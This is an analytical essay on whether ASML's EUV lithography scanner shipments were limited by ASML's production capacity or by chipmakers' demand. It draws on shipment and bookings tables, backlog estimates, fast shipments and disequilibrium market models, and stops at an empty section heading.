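# Whether EUV scanner shipments have been limited by ASML's supply or by chipmakers' demand

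## EUV scanners, their buyers, and how a shipment count can mislead

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest patterns on computer chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is their only maker, and a handful of chipmakers buy nearly all of them. ASML reported 26 scanners for 2019, 44 for 2024 and 48 for 2025. Almost every leading AI chip depends on these machines. The yearly numbers could be either the most that ASML could build or the most that chipmakers were willing to take. Any estimate of how many scanners ASML could deliver if demand for AI chips rose far beyond anything seen so far depends heavily on which limit applied in which years.

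### What the machine does

A lithography scanner projects a pattern from a master copy (the reticle) onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, moves the wafer a little, and prints again. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, whose shortest wavelength is 193 nanometres, still print most of a chip's many layers. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality* describes a process in which a laser hits a flying drop of tin with two pulses, vaporising the tin and producing the light, up to 50,000 times a second. Mirrors steer the light to the wafer through a vacuum, because even air absorbs it.

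The smallest feature a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength, NA is the numerical aperture (roughly, how much light the optics gather) and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. ASML's standard "low-NA" EUV scanners, the NXE series, have an NA of 0.33, and its newer "high-NA" scanners, the EXE series, have an NA of 0.55. With k₁ at about 0.32, the formula gives 13 nanometres for low-NA and 8 for high-NA, which match the resolutions in Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

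Chipmakers can also make small features with DUV light by splitting one layer over several exposures. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps this way, compared with nine using EUV. The Chinese firm SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips with DUV. EUV is therefore cheaper and simpler, but not strictly the only option. The leading makers have settled on EUV for the critical layers of the most advanced logic chips (processors) and DRAM (working memory).

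Low-NA and high-NA scanners are nearly separate markets. A current low-NA machine costs roughly $180 million and a high-NA machine about $380 million. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, has said it will not use high-NA for its A16 or A14 chip generations. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives 2027 as the year high-NA should start to support volume production. Of the 48 EUV scanners in the 2025 figure, 44 were low-NA and four were high-NA. A combined total could hide a shortage of one kind and slack in the other.

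Scanners also differ in printing capacity, so a shipment count doesn't show how much capacity was added. The latest low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, handles 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the model before it, so 44 of the new machines can process about as many wafers as 60 of the old. During 2025 ASML also upgraded many NXE:3800E scanners already installed in customers' factories, which added EUV capacity that shipment figures don't include.

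### Five buyers

TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron buy nearly all EUV scanners. TSMC makes almost all leading AI processors, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory packaged with them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Intel makes its own processors and received the first high-NA scanner in December 2023.

EUV scanners have so few buyers that one company's plans can shift total shipments. ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38% of its net sales in 2025. Those sales include DUV scanners and servicing, which ASML sells to many more firms, so EUV sales are presumably even more concentrated. In early 2026 SK Hynix placed a single order for roughly 30 EUV scanners over two years, or about 15 a year, which is close to a third of the 2025 total.

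### From forecast to sale

Well before ordering a scanner, a chipmaker tells ASML which factories ("fabs") it plans to build or refit and when it expects to want machines for them. According to ASML's *Earnings Call Transcript* for the fourth quarter of 2024, the company bases its sales guidance mainly on these plans, because orders are uneven and a poor guide to the business from quarter to quarter.

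ASML and its suppliers use the forecasts to start building the modules, the large sub-assemblies such as the optics and the light source, many months before final assembly. Outside suppliers provide about 80% of ASML's bill of materials. The critical one is Carl Zeiss SMT, the sole source of the mirrors and other optics, and ASML acknowledges that Zeiss's production capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can produce. "ASML's capacity" therefore means the capacity of a chain of companies. The lead time is the time from start to delivery, but some sources count it from the start of the modules and others from the order, so their figures for the same machine can be quite different.

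ASML's *Financial statements US GAAP Q4 2024* states that the company adds a customer's formal order to net bookings once it has accepted a written authorisation. Net bookings are the value of new orders in a period after cancellations and adjustments. The order is then part of the backlog, which ASML defines as the value of accepted orders not yet recorded as sales. Total bookings and backlog are sums of money covering DUV as well as EUV machines, so neither converts directly into a number of EUV scanners.

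ASML assembles the scanner in its own clean rooms and ships it. According to Intel, a high-NA scanner arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to put together on site. The buyer must also have the building, clean room and power for the scanner in place, which is called fab readiness. High-NA machines can require substantial changes to an existing fab. A chipmaker whose fab is late or whose sales have weakened may ask ASML for a pushout, a later delivery than the two had agreed.

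The last step is recognition, when the scanner counts as a sale in the accounts. For some customers, ASML uses "fast shipments", which move part of the final testing and the formal acceptance from its own factory to the customer's site. The machine arrives sooner, but ASML typically can't book the revenue until the customer accepts it, so a scanner that ships in December may appear in the next year's sales. In the fourth quarter of 2024, ASML recognised revenue on two high-NA scanners and shipped a third. The two measures are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML shipped 48 EUV systems in 2025, but ASML gives 48 as the number recognised as sales. The figure of 26 for 2019 counts shipments.

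### The smaller of demand and capacity

The market for EUV scanners is supply-limited when buyers who are ready to install at the going price want more scanners than ASML can deliver. It is demand-limited when ASML could deliver more than such buyers want. (Chinese chipmakers fall outside both definitions. Export controls have kept ASML from ever selling an EUV scanner to China, whatever a Chinese firm might pay.) In either case the same rule holds, if deliveries go smoothly:

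shipments = min(demand, capacity)

Suppose ASML can deliver 60 scanners in a year. If buyers want 50, it ships 50 and could have delivered ten more. If buyers want 90, it ships 60 and leaves 30 orders unfilled. Someone who knows that capacity was 60 can tell these two cases apart, but the shipment count alone isn't enough, because ASML would also ship 50 if buyers wanted 90 and it could deliver only 50. A count of 50 shows only that demand and capacity were each at least 50. Even when shipments are known to equal capacity, the count doesn't show how large the shortage was. If ASML ships all 60 scanners it can deliver, demand could have been 61 or 200.

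Even when ASML ships fewer scanners in a year than its stated capacity (the number it says it can deliver that year), supply may have limited shipments for part of the year. If ASML can build 30 scanners in each half of the year, and buyers want 20 in the first half and 40 in the second, it ships 20 and then 30. The total is 50, although capacity and demand for the year were both 60. ASML could have built ten scanners early and stored them, at roughly $180 million apiece. If buyers instead want 40 in the first half and 20 in the second, the ten unfilled orders wait a few months and all 60 scanners ship.

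### Telling the regimes apart

Economists worked on this problem half a century ago, with housing as the example. Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, began from the observation that when a market does not clear, the quantity traded need not equal both what buyers wanted to buy and what sellers wanted to sell. In its simplest form the set-up has three lines:

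D = a·X + u
S = b·Z + v
Q = min(D, S)

Demand D depends on conditions X, supply S depends on other conditions Z, and u and v represent chance. The observer sees Q. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, calls the third line the short-side rule.

Jaffee and Fair developed four ways of recovering the two hidden quantities, which differ mainly in how they use information about price-setting. A rising price suggests that buyers wanted more than they got, so that Q equals supply, and a falling price suggests that Q equals demand. Nelson and Maddala (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, set out a range of assumptions, from no price information at all, through a price whose direction shows whether supply or demand was the limit, to a price that moves with both excess demand and chance. Sorting periods by the direction of price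 skews a simple estimate, because the periods placed in the demand group are disproportionately those in which demand happened to be weak. Kelejian and Fair (1974), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, modified one of the original methods so that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate.

The version without prices can in principle sort the periods from X and Z, but it needs a lot of data. The housing study had 126 monthly observations. EUV scanners entered high-volume chipmaking in 2019, which leaves seven full years of sales to about five firms, too little data for a regression to be very useful. The same logic still applies, though. The quantity needs a second signal beside it, and price is only one candidate. If ASML holds its prices steady through a shortage, the shortage has to appear somewhere else, most likely in the queue or the delivery time.

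### Unfinished fabs and capacity chosen in advance

The definitions above count only buyers who are ready to install. Suppose chipmakers want 90 scanners, ASML can deliver 60, and finished fabs have room for 50. ASML ships 50. The year counts as demand-limited under these definitions, even though chipmakers still want more scanners and are held back only by fab construction.

A shortage of chips does not prove a shortage of scanners. Epoch AI reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can get, and judges that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. ASML attributes the imbalance between chip supply and demand partly to the modest capacity that manufacturers added after the memory market fell severely in 2023. Chips can run short today because chipmakers bought too little equipment a few years ago, when demand may well have been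 the limit on ASML's sales.

ASML plans production capacity on assumptions about future demand, and warns investors that wrong assumptions could leave it with too much capacity or too little. Expansion takes buildings, permits, trained staff and matching investment by suppliers, so this year's capacity largely reflects what ASML expected some time ago. Even in a clearly supply-limited year, shipments show only what ASML and its suppliers had prepared to build, and they might have prepared to build much more if they had expected more demand. The difference between what they prepared to build and what they could have prepared to build matters most under takeoff-level demand, which is demand for chips when AI progress makes extra computing power worth far more than it costs to make.

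### The signals available

Six kinds of evidence can supplement the shipment count. Each looks different in a supply-limited market than in a demand-limited one, but each can also mislead for at least one ordinary reason.

| Evidence | Supply-limited | Demand-limited | What can blur it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments against stated capacity | At or near capacity | Well below capacity | Late parts; delayed recognition; a stated capacity that ASML has already trimmed to expected orders |
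| Bookings and backlog | Orders outrun deliveries and waits lengthen | ASML works through old orders faster than new ones arrive | Lumpy orders; buyers who order early to hold a place |
| Delays | ASML delivers late; other buyers take any slot that comes free | Buyers ask for pushouts and the slots stay empty | Unfinished fabs |
| Prices | The same machine gets dearer by more than its costs explain | Flat prices or concessions | New models that print more wafers; a seller that avoids charging what a shortage would bear |
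| Company statements | Buyers complain of too few machines; ASML admits it cannot fill orders | ASML describes cautious customers | Both sides have commercial reasons for what they say |
| Changes in capacity | ASML and Zeiss hurry to expand | They slow or postpone expansion | Expansion follows expected demand, which may differ from present demand |

Backlog and pushouts (postponed deliveries) are especially easy to over-read. Scanners take so long to build that ASML will have a backlog in good years and bad, so the backlog's size relative to a year's deliveries, and whether it is growing or shrinking, mean more than its existence. The meaning of a pushout depends on whether another buyer takes the delivery slot. If one chipmaker postpones ten scanners and another takes them the same year, total shipments don't change, and the second chipmaker was evidently waiting. If the ten slots stay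 empty, ASML had capacity that no buyer was ready to use.

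## Shipments compared with ASML's targets and stated capacity

ASML doesn't publish yearly figures for how many EUV scanners it could have built. At the start of a year, it often announces how many it plans to ship, and sometimes how many it can build. A year later, it reports either how many it shipped or how many it recognised as sales. Comparing the plan with the result is the most direct way to check whether output fell short, as long as both figures measure the same thing.

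### The record from 2018 to 2026

*ASML Ramps Up EUV Scanners Production* (Shilov, 2020) gives ASML's targets and shipments for 2018 and 2019 and its plans for 2020 and 2021. *'Super Eul' ASML Sold 42 EUV Machines Last Year* (Jeong, 2022) reports sales of 31 machines in 2020 and 42 in 2021. Both counts for 2022 and the plan for 2023 come from ASML's January results call (ASML, 2023), and the build capacities for those two years come from its press conference at the time. The later yearly figures are in ASML's *Financial performance* for 2024 and for 2025 and in its July results (ASML, 2026). The latest quarterly count is from *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026).

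| Year | Opening target | Stated capacity | Shipped | Recognised | Count as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | – | 18 | – | 90% |
| 2019 | 30 | – | 26 | – | 87% |
| 2020 | 35 | – | – | 31 | 89% |
| 2021 | 45–50 at first, later about 40 | – | – | 42 | 84–93%, or 105% |
| 2022 | – | about 50 | 54 | 40 | 108% or 80% (of capacity) |
| 2023 | about 60 | about 60 | – | 53 | 88% |
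| 2024 | – | – | – | 44 (42 low-NA, 2 high-NA) | – |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 48 (44 low-NA, 4 high-NA) | – |
| 2026 | about 65 low-NA | about 65 low-NA | – | 17 in the third quarter | year unfinished |

A dash marks a missing figure. For 2022 the last column measures against stated capacity, in the absence of a target.

A ratio near 100% doesn't mean that ASML was building all it could, because an opening target combines what ASML thinks it can build with what it expects customers to take. The target will be close to capacity when orders are plentiful, but close to expected demand when they are thin, so ASML can then hit it with part of its factory idle.

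Whether ASML met its target for 2021 depends on which target is used. In January 2020 it was preparing capacity for 45 to 50 systems in 2021, but it later cut the plan to about 40 because it expected less demand. It sold 42, about two more than the second plan and at least three fewer than the first. Demand then exceeded the reduced capacity. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2022), which contains its 2021 results, says customers were asking for more systems than it had the capacity to produce.

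In 2020, ASML fell short of its target for the number of EUV systems but roughly met its target for EUV sales. It had planned sales of about €4.5 billion from 35 systems. Its 2021 EUV sales were €6.3 billion, up 41%, which implies that 2020 sales were also about €4.5 billion, but from 31 systems. Average revenue per system was therefore about €144 million, compared with the €129 million implied by the plan.

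### The four scanners that slipped out of 2019

ASML shipped 26 EUV scanners in 2019, four short of its target of 30. It had shipped 18 by the end of September. According to WikiChip Fuse's *ASML Q4* (2020), ASML then lowered its plan for the last quarter from twelve to eight. It shipped those eight and moved the other four into early 2020.

ASML's explanation, quoted by Shilov, was "temporary supply constraints in the NXE:3400C ramp". The NXE:3400C, the new low-NA model, had a newer light source and could process more than 170 wafers an hour, compared with 125 to 155 for the earlier NXE:3400B. In its final form, it was to cost about 30% more. Six of the eight scanners ASML shipped in the last quarter were NXE:3400Cs, and WikiChip Fuse estimates that three more shipped the quarter before.

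ASML had an interest in blaming its suppliers rather than its customers for the missed target, but other evidence supports its explanation. ASML postponed the four sales rather than losing them. It shipped eight scanners that quarter, its highest quarterly total up to then, and took nine new orders. WikiChip Fuse estimated that ASML had 49 unfilled EUV orders, nearly two years' shipments at the 2019 rate. Even half that number would have left buyers waiting.

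The evidence is weaker on how general the shortage was. ASML described a problem with one new model, the NXE:3400C, in its first months of production. It didn't say that its whole EUV factory was at capacity, and it could have had room to build more NXE:3400Bs, which buyers may no longer have wanted. Shilov writes more broadly that demand consistently exceeded supply and kept ASML from meeting its targets in both 2018 and 2019, but he gives no specific cause for the two-scanner shortfall in 2018.

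ASML's 2020 target of 35 scanners included the four delayed from 2019, so only 31 were additional. The combined target for 2019 and 2020 was therefore 61. ASML delivered 57, if the 31 scanners it recognised revenue on in 2020 are a fair guide to shipments, which leaves a shortfall of four. Adding the two yearly shortfalls gives eight because it counts the delayed scanners twice.

### Fast shipments, and two different totals for 2022

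In January 2020 ASML was already looking for ways to build more scanners, and it chose to reduce cycle time, the weeks between starting a scanner in the clean room and shipping it. Cutting cycle time from 17 weeks to 14 would raise a clean-room bay's output from about three scanners a year to almost four. Shilov reports that ASML was confident that shorter cycle times would bring its total output above 50 a year. To go above 60, it would have to use the building it was putting up for high-NA scanners.

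ASML can shorten the production cycle with fast shipments, which leave the final tests and acceptance to the customer's fab. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said on the 2023 call that this saved three or four weeks. ASML normally records a sale when the scanner ships, because the customer takes on the risk of the machine then, but it records fast shipments later. Peter Wennink, then chief executive, said ASML had resorted to them because it was late and customers wanted more than it could make. Their widespread use is some evidence of a supply limit.

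In January 2022 ASML expected the practice to push revenue from six EUV systems into 2023. By the end of the year the number was 14. ASML had shipped 54 EUV scanners and recognised 40, with 18 shipped and 13 recognised in the fourth quarter alone. The relation between the two counts is simple bookkeeping:

recognised = shipped + awaiting acceptance at the start of the year − awaiting acceptance at the end

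In 2022, ASML shipped 54 EUV scanners and recognised revenue on 40, so the number awaiting acceptance rose by 14 over the year. A few more may already have been waiting at the start of the year, since ASML shipped 12 in the last quarter of 2021 and recognised revenue on 11 (ASML, 2022).

ASML's 2022 total depends on whether scanners are counted when they ship or when their sales are recognised. ASML shipped 54 scanners that year, 108% of its build capacity of around 50. It recognised sales of 40, or 80% of capacity, which would suggest that a fifth of capacity went unused. Recognised sales dipped from 42 in 2021 to 40 in 2022, then rose by about a third to 53 in 2023. Using the shipped figure for 2022 changes the series to 42, 54 and 53, which puts the jump a year earlier.

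ASML shipped 54 scanners against a stated capacity of "around 50". Rounding may explain some of the excess, but fast shipments probably explain more. On the 2023 call, Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, suggested that cutting a month from the cycle would let ASML ship an extra month's worth of scanners that year, or five on a base of 60. Dassen agreed that this was "directionally correct" and said that ASML's output already included some of the benefit. If parts keep arriving at the same rate, this gain happens only once, because the scanners already in the factory leave a month earlier and output then falls back to the rate at which parts come in. Without an extra month's output of four or five scanners, ASML would have shipped about 50, close to its stated capacity. The near match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to treat 54 as a rate that ASML could have sustained.

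If the number of clean-room bays were the limit, shortening the production cycle from 17 weeks to 14 would bring a lasting increase in output. A factory that finishes 60 scanners a year at 17 weeks each would finish about 73 at 14 weeks, as long as ASML's suppliers could deliver enough modules. Dassen assumed in his answer that ASML would first fix its supply-chain problems and return to its regular 17-week cycle, so a shortage of parts was evidently still limiting output.

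The value of delayed sales doesn't give a reliable count of EUV scanners. ASML (2023) put its fast shipments awaiting recognition at about €3.1 billion. Its 2022 EUV revenue was €7 billion from 40 systems, an average of €175 million each, so the 14 EUV scanners would account for roughly €2.5 billion. The rest presumably came from DUV scanners. Dividing the full €3.1 billion by the average price of an EUV scanner would give about 18 machines rather than 14.

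### What the recognised total for 2023 can say about shipments

ASML planned to ship around 60 EUV scanners in 2023 and recognised revenue from 53. Shipments and recognised sales can differ, as they did in 2022, but ASML expected them to be close in 2023. It forecast that as much fast-shipment revenue would move out of the year as had moved into it. It also forecast that EUV revenue would grow by around 40%, to about €9.8 billion, and suggested an average price of €165 million to €170 million. Those figures imply 58 or 59 recognised systems, so ASML fell at least five short on either measure.

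The number of scanners ASML shipped in 2023 depends on how many were awaiting customers' acceptance at the end of December. If 14 were waiting at both the start and the end of the year, ASML shipped 53. If 14 were waiting at the start and none at the end, it shipped 39. For ASML to have shipped the full 60, the number waiting would have had to rise from 14 to 21. ASML was also asking customers to take on the full risk of fast-shipped scanners at delivery, which would have let it record those sales immediately. If any customers agreed, the earlier sales would have raised the recognised total relative to the number shipped.

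The same problem affects high-NA scanners on a smaller scale. Intel received the first one in December 2023, but ASML recognised no high-NA sales until 2024, when it recognised two. Because there are only a handful of these machines a year, one late acceptance can change the annual total by a large percentage.

### Whose shortfall

The shares for 2019, 2020 and 2023 are almost the same, at 87%, 89% and 88%. The 2019 shortfall came from a supply problem, while in 2023 ASML lowered its EUV forecast during the year after buyers put off deliveries. The table alone doesn't show this difference.

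Shipments equal the smaller of demand and capacity, so planning for 60 scanners and delivering 53 shows only that demand, capacity or both were below 60. The shortfall could have originated with ASML, a supplier or a chipmaker. Whether demand or capacity limits shipments can also change during a year. In January 2023 ASML still described itself as supply-constrained.

Shipments fell furthest below stated capacity in 2024 and 2025, for which the table has no target. If ASML could still build 60 low-NA scanners a year, as it said it could in 2023, then the 42 it recognised in 2024 were 70% of capacity and the 44 in 2025 were 73%. If supply had been the limit, ASML would have had to lose more than a quarter of its EUV capacity while, by its own account, it was investing to expand, which seems unlikely. ASML attributes the weaker low-NA sales of 2024 to changes in its market, including postponed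 fabs. But the figure of 60 was the capacity of the whole supply chain in a year when ASML was pushing for output, and suppliers may have slowed down once orders did. ASML could probably have delivered well over 42 scanners in 2024, but not necessarily as many as 60.

The plan for 2026 gives some support to this reading. ASML puts its low-NA capacity for the year at around 65, almost half as many again as it recognised in 2025. An increase of that size within a year is much easier if the buildings and equipment are already there. (It is still well short of the 90 a year that ASML had once planned to be able to build by 2025 or 2026.)

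ASML sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 68 a year, which would be about on plan. That total doesn't separate low-NA from high-NA machines, and one quarter is a weak guide to a full year. Jeong gives the quarterly sales for 2021 as 7, 9, 15 and 11, so the best quarter's annual rate was 60, but the year's total was 42. ASML shipped 18 scanners in the last quarter of 2022, a rate of 72 a year, which is far above its stated capacity. Busy quarters like these can include machines that were delayed earlier.

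### Wafer capacity that unit counts miss

The printing capacity of the EUV scanners sold each year has grown faster than unit sales since 2019 because newer models process more wafers an hour. If WikiChip Fuse is right that the 26 scanners sold in 2019 were 17 NXE:3400Bs and nine NXE:3400Cs, they could process at most about 4,200 wafers an hour at their rated speeds. The 44 low-NA scanners sold in 2025 could process about 9,700 if all of them were NXE:3800Es, which are rated at 220 wafers an hour. Unit sales rose by 69%, but the scanners' combined capacity more than doubled. Some of the 44 may have been older models, and actual output also depends on how many EUV exposures each wafer needs, but neither factor could eliminate the difference.

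The next model will widen the gap between the number of scanners shipped and the capacity they add. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts the NXE:3800F, due in early 2027, at 260 wafers an hour and the current NXE:3800E at 230, slightly above the 3800E's earlier rating. At those speeds, 65 of the new scanners could do the work of about 73 current ones. Running without a break, each new scanner would make 21,600 more exposures a month than a current one.

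Reliability also affects how many wafers chipmakers can print with the scanners they already have. In early 2020 ASML expected EUV scanners to be available for use close to 90% of the time, compared with more than 98% for DUV scanners. Raising availability from 80% to 90% lets a scanner print 12.5% more wafers.

Upgrades to installed scanners can add even more, because so many are now installed. The counts in the table, with recognised sales for 2022, add up to about 300 EUV scanners from 2018 to 2025. If upgrades made all of them 5% faster, the gain would equal 15 additional scanners, or about a third of the low-NA total for 2025. Not every scanner can take every upgrade, so this is only an indication of scale. ASML says that upgrades in 2025 moved a substantial part of its EUV system revenue into the category for servicing and upgrading installed machines. EUV system sales for that year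 therefore understate what customers spent on EUV capacity.

When new scanners are scarce, upgrades to installed scanners give chipmakers some of the capacity that ASML can't deliver as new machines. ASML completed more upgrades in the last quarter of 2021 for this reason. At the start of 2023, when chipmakers were running their scanners below full capacity to reduce stocks of chips, ASML expected upgrade sales to fall. Upgrades have since become a large business again. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, revenue from installed machines was about €400 million above ASML's guidance, largely because of demand for upgrades.

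Upgrades can also reduce the number of new scanners a chipmaker needs. If a fab's ten scanners each become 10% faster, it gains the equivalent of an eleventh and may postpone buying one. Some of the gap between 44 low-NA scanners in 2025 and the 60 that ASML had once been able to build may therefore exist because chipmakers got the extra EUV capacity they wanted by upgrading machines they already owned.

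## The order backlog and the slowdown in orders of 2023 and 2024

A large order book, which includes scanners that customers have ordered but not yet received, does not necessarily mean that ASML's supply is limiting shipments. The order book points to a shortage in 2021 and 2022. But it was still worth almost €36 billion at the end of 2024, a year in which ASML recognised revenue on only 44 EUV scanners and could probably have delivered more.

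### Net bookings from 2021 to 2025

ASML published its net bookings every quarter until the end of 2025, and usually reported the EUV portion separately. The table shows total and EUV bookings in billions of euros.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year | Year-end backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, all systems | 4.74 | 8.27 | 6.18 | 7.05 | 26.24 | – |
| 2021, EUV | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 12.7 | – |
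| 2022, all systems | 6.98 | 8.46 | 8.92 | 6.32 | 30.67 | 40.4 |
| 2022, EUV | 2.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 15.1 | – |
| 2023, all systems | 3.75 | 4.50 | 2.60 | 9.19 | 20.04 | – |
| 2023, EUV | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| 2024, all systems | 3.61 | 5.57 | 2.63 | 7.09 | 18.90 | 35.9 |
| 2024, EUV | 0.66 | – | 1.4 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 2025, all systems | 3.9 | 5.54 | 5.40 | 13.16 | 28.04 | 38.8 |
| 2025, EUV | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 14.5 | 25.5 |

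The bookings come from ASML's quarterly results published from April 2021 to January 2026, except those of January and July 2024. Roger Dassen gave the EUV part of the 2025 backlog in an interview transcribed in MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. The yearly EUV figures are sums of the quarterly figures, and a dash marks a missing figure.

ASML twice changed what it included in its bookings during these years. It began including high-NA scanners in the last quarter of 2021. From its January 2023 results onwards, it also included adjustments for inflation, so bookings could rise slightly without new scanner orders. Neither change is large enough to account for the swings in the table.

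In 2021 and 2022, ASML took orders worth about twice its system sales. In the first quarter of 2023, bookings were 46% lower than a year earlier, which BNN Bloomberg reported was probably in line with a wider slowdown in the chip industry. EUV orders were lowest in the third quarter of 2023, at €0.5 billion, or about three scanners at the average price ASML had suggested for that year. ASML was then recognising revenue on about 13 scanners a quarter. It said at the time that the industry was working through "the bottom of the cycle" and that it expected 2024 to be a transition year.

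The slump was interrupted in the last quarter of 2023, when bookings rose to €9.19 billion, then a record. They fell to €3.61 billion the next quarter, of which only €656 million was for EUV. In the third quarter of 2024 they fell to €2.63 billion. EUV accounted for €1.4 billion of that, enough to buy about seven scanners at that year's average price of €189 million, while ASML recognised revenue from 11 in the same quarter.

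In the third quarter of 2025, ASML booked €5.4 billion of orders, including €3.6 billion for EUV. Both figures were at least double those of the low quarter a year earlier. Even so, orders in the first nine months of 2025 (€14.9 billion) were smaller than system sales in the same period (€16.9 billion). Nearly half of the year's orders came in the last quarter, when, according to Dassen, customers had become more confident that AI demand would last.

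That record was also the last quarterly bookings figure. Techzine's *ASML bookings nearly double expectations on AI demand* reports that ASML would drop bookings from future quarterly reports because they did not accurately reflect the momentum of its business. The table partly supports this explanation. Bookings more than tripled between the third and fourth quarters of 2023, then fell by more than 60% in the next quarter, and it is hard to believe that chipmakers' plans changed that much in six months. For 2026, outsiders must rely on less regular evidence, mainly what ASML tells analysts and reporters.

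### How many years of sales the order book held

ASML entered 2021 with enough EUV orders to keep delivering for roughly a year without a new one. *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021) reports that Dassen put the EUV order book at €6.2 billion at the end of 2020, and EUV sales in 2021 were €6.3 billion. At the average price of 2021, the order book amounted to about 41 scanners, and ASML sold 42 that year.

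ASML's figures also allow estimates for some of the years between 2020 and 2025, because new orders add to the order book and recognised sales reduce it:

order book at year-end = order book at the start + net bookings − recognised sales

Adding the bookings of 2021 to a starting EUV order book of €6.2 billion and subtracting that year's sales gives about €12.6 billion at the end of 2021. The same calculation for 2022, when EUV sales were €7 billion, gives about €20.7 billion at the end of that year. The order book at the end of 2024 can be estimated from the €25.5 billion that Dassen gave for 2025, by adding back the sales of 2025 and subtracting that year's bookings. If the 48 scanners of 2025 sold for €190 million to €250 million each, sales were €9 billion to €12 billion, and the order book at the end of 2024 would have been €20 billion to €23 billion.

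| End of | EUV order book (€ billion) | EUV sales in the next year (€ billion) | Years of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 2021 | about 12.6 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 2022 | about 20.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | about 20–23 | about 9–12 | about 2 |
| 2025 | 25.5 | about 12 for low-NA alone | about 2 at most |

The last row is based on the 65 low-NA scanners ASML plans for 2026, priced at the 2024 EUV average. Sales of high-NA scanners or higher prices would lower the ratio.

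Two checks suggest that the estimates are roughly right. According to Tom's Hardware, the backlog included well over 100 EUV scanners in October 2022. At that year's average price of €175 million, 100 scanners would be worth €17.5 billion, which fits an order book of around €20 billion. The same method applied to all of ASML's systems gives a backlog of €35.6 billion at the end of 2024, close to the €35.9 billion that ASML reported.

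Fast shipments inflate the ratios for 2021 and 2022. The order book at the end of 2022 still included about 14 EUV scanners, worth about €2.5 billion in total, that customers had received but not yet accepted. Excluding them lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 2.0. For the end of 2021, counting all 54 scanners shipped in 2022 instead of the 40 recognised as revenue lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3.

Even after these corrections, the ratio would put the shortage in the wrong years. It was only about one at the start of 2021, just before demand exceeded what ASML could supply, but about two at the end of 2024, when ASML was delivering well below its earlier stated capacity.

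### Whether a large backlog proves a supply limit

ASML's backlog, worth tens of billions of euros, includes DUV scanners as well as EUV scanners, so its size alone doesn't prove that customers want more EUV scanners than ASML can make. In October 2022 it had about six DUV scanners for every EUV scanner, though the EUV machines cost far more. At the end of 2025, EUV made up 66% of the backlog's value. Chinese customers, who can't buy EUV scanners, accounted for about 20%, or nearly €8 billion.

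Total sales also obscured much of the weakness in EUV in 2024. ASML's EUV sales fell by 9% that year, while its DUV sales rose by 4% and China accounted for 41% of all system sales.

Some orders are also for delivery years ahead. Heise's *Lithography systems* notes that ASML doesn't disclose the delivery dates of the systems in its backlog. High-NA scanners are the clearest case. ASML took four orders for its first high-NA model in 2018, and the first machine reached a customer at the end of 2023. It took the first order for the next model, the EXE:5200, in early 2022, and Christophe Fouquet, now chief executive, said in January 2026 that Intel had accepted its first one. These customers waited four or five years because ASML was still developing the machines, so the wait doesn't show how many finished scanners it could build.

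Every EUV customer had ordered high-NA scanners by October 2022. Heise puts their price at around €350 million each, so 20 orders would add about €7 billion to the EUV order book without any increase in demand for low-NA machines.

The backlog also shrinks slowly when demand weakens. In July 2023 ASML reported that customers had become more cautious, but it still had a backlog of around €38 billion, built up mostly during the two boom years. From the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, through all the weak quarters in the table, the backlog fell by only 11%. ASML had entered 2023 with orders worth nearly two years of system sales, so it could keep delivering for a long time while few new orders came in.

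Some backlog is normal, but if customers wait much longer than a scanner takes to build, the extra wait is evidence of scarcity, because other customers must be ahead of them. If a scanner took a year to build and the order book equaled two years' sales, half of the order book would be work in progress and the other half would be a queue.

Dassen said in January 2021 that the orders ASML had placed with its suppliers, which it had cut back during the pandemic, would limit EUV output that year. ASML could therefore do little in January to raise output even by December, so the normal lead time from ordering parts to delivering a scanner was probably about a year. By this standard, the order book contained almost no queue at the start of 2021 and about a year's queue at the end of 2022.

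But the reply assumes that the customers in the queue want their scanners sooner than ASML has promised them. A chipmaker that orders a scanner in 2022 for a fab due to open in 2025 loses nothing by waiting three years. In October 2022 Dassen said that customers were building capacity "also beyond 2023". The value of the order book doesn't distinguish this chipmaker from one whose clean room is already empty for lack of scanners.

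Whether customers take early delivery when they can is more informative. In 2024 ASML probably had unused delivery slots, yet it ended the year with an EUV order book of about two years' sales. If many of those customers had been ready to install scanners, they would presumably have taken the slots. Some may not have had a finished fab, and others had put off their plans. In 2021 and 2022, by contrast, customers accepted scanners that ASML had not finished testing in order to get them a few weeks earlier, so the customers waiting in those years were probably ready for their scanners.

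The same uncertainty applies to part of the 2025 backlog. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* (2026) says that ASML's management named customers' fab readiness as one of the main factors in near-term deliveries.

### Over-ordering and early ordering

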